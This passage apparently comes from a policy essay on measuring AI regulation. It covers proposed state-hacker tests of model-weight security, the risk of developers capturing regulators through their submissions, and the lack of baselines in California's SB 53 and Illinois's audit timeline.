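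The dispute over protecting weights from states is the hardest to settle, because only governments have hackers skilled enough for a fair test. A national hacking unit could try to steal a dummy file the size of a model's weights, with the developer's permission and a fixed budget. Three failed attempts would still allow a success rate of up to 63%, so how the hackers got in and how soon staff noticed would matter more than how often they succeeded. If the unit stole the file even from companies with expensive upgrades, the case for spending the money on everyday security instead would be stronger. If a data center built to the SL5 standard stopped the unit, a legal deadline would look more reasonable. Either result would matter less if open models started catching up faster.

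### Getting the data

Developers hold the data for most of these studies and have a stake in the results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examines the evidence in public comments on US AI policy, describes the danger of "information capture," in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Regulators can reduce this danger by choosing the question and the measure before a company submits anything. A lack of reported flaws is not reassuring, because testers with limited access often miss them, as Bengio and colleagues note.

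In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues call California's approach an experiment that could inform federal policy. But SB 53 does not require the state to record a baseline or say in advance what result would count as success. California can no longer do this properly for the duties that began in January 2026. The Illinois audits don't start until January 1, 2028, so that state and the developers have all of 2027 to record what internal teams find without audits.
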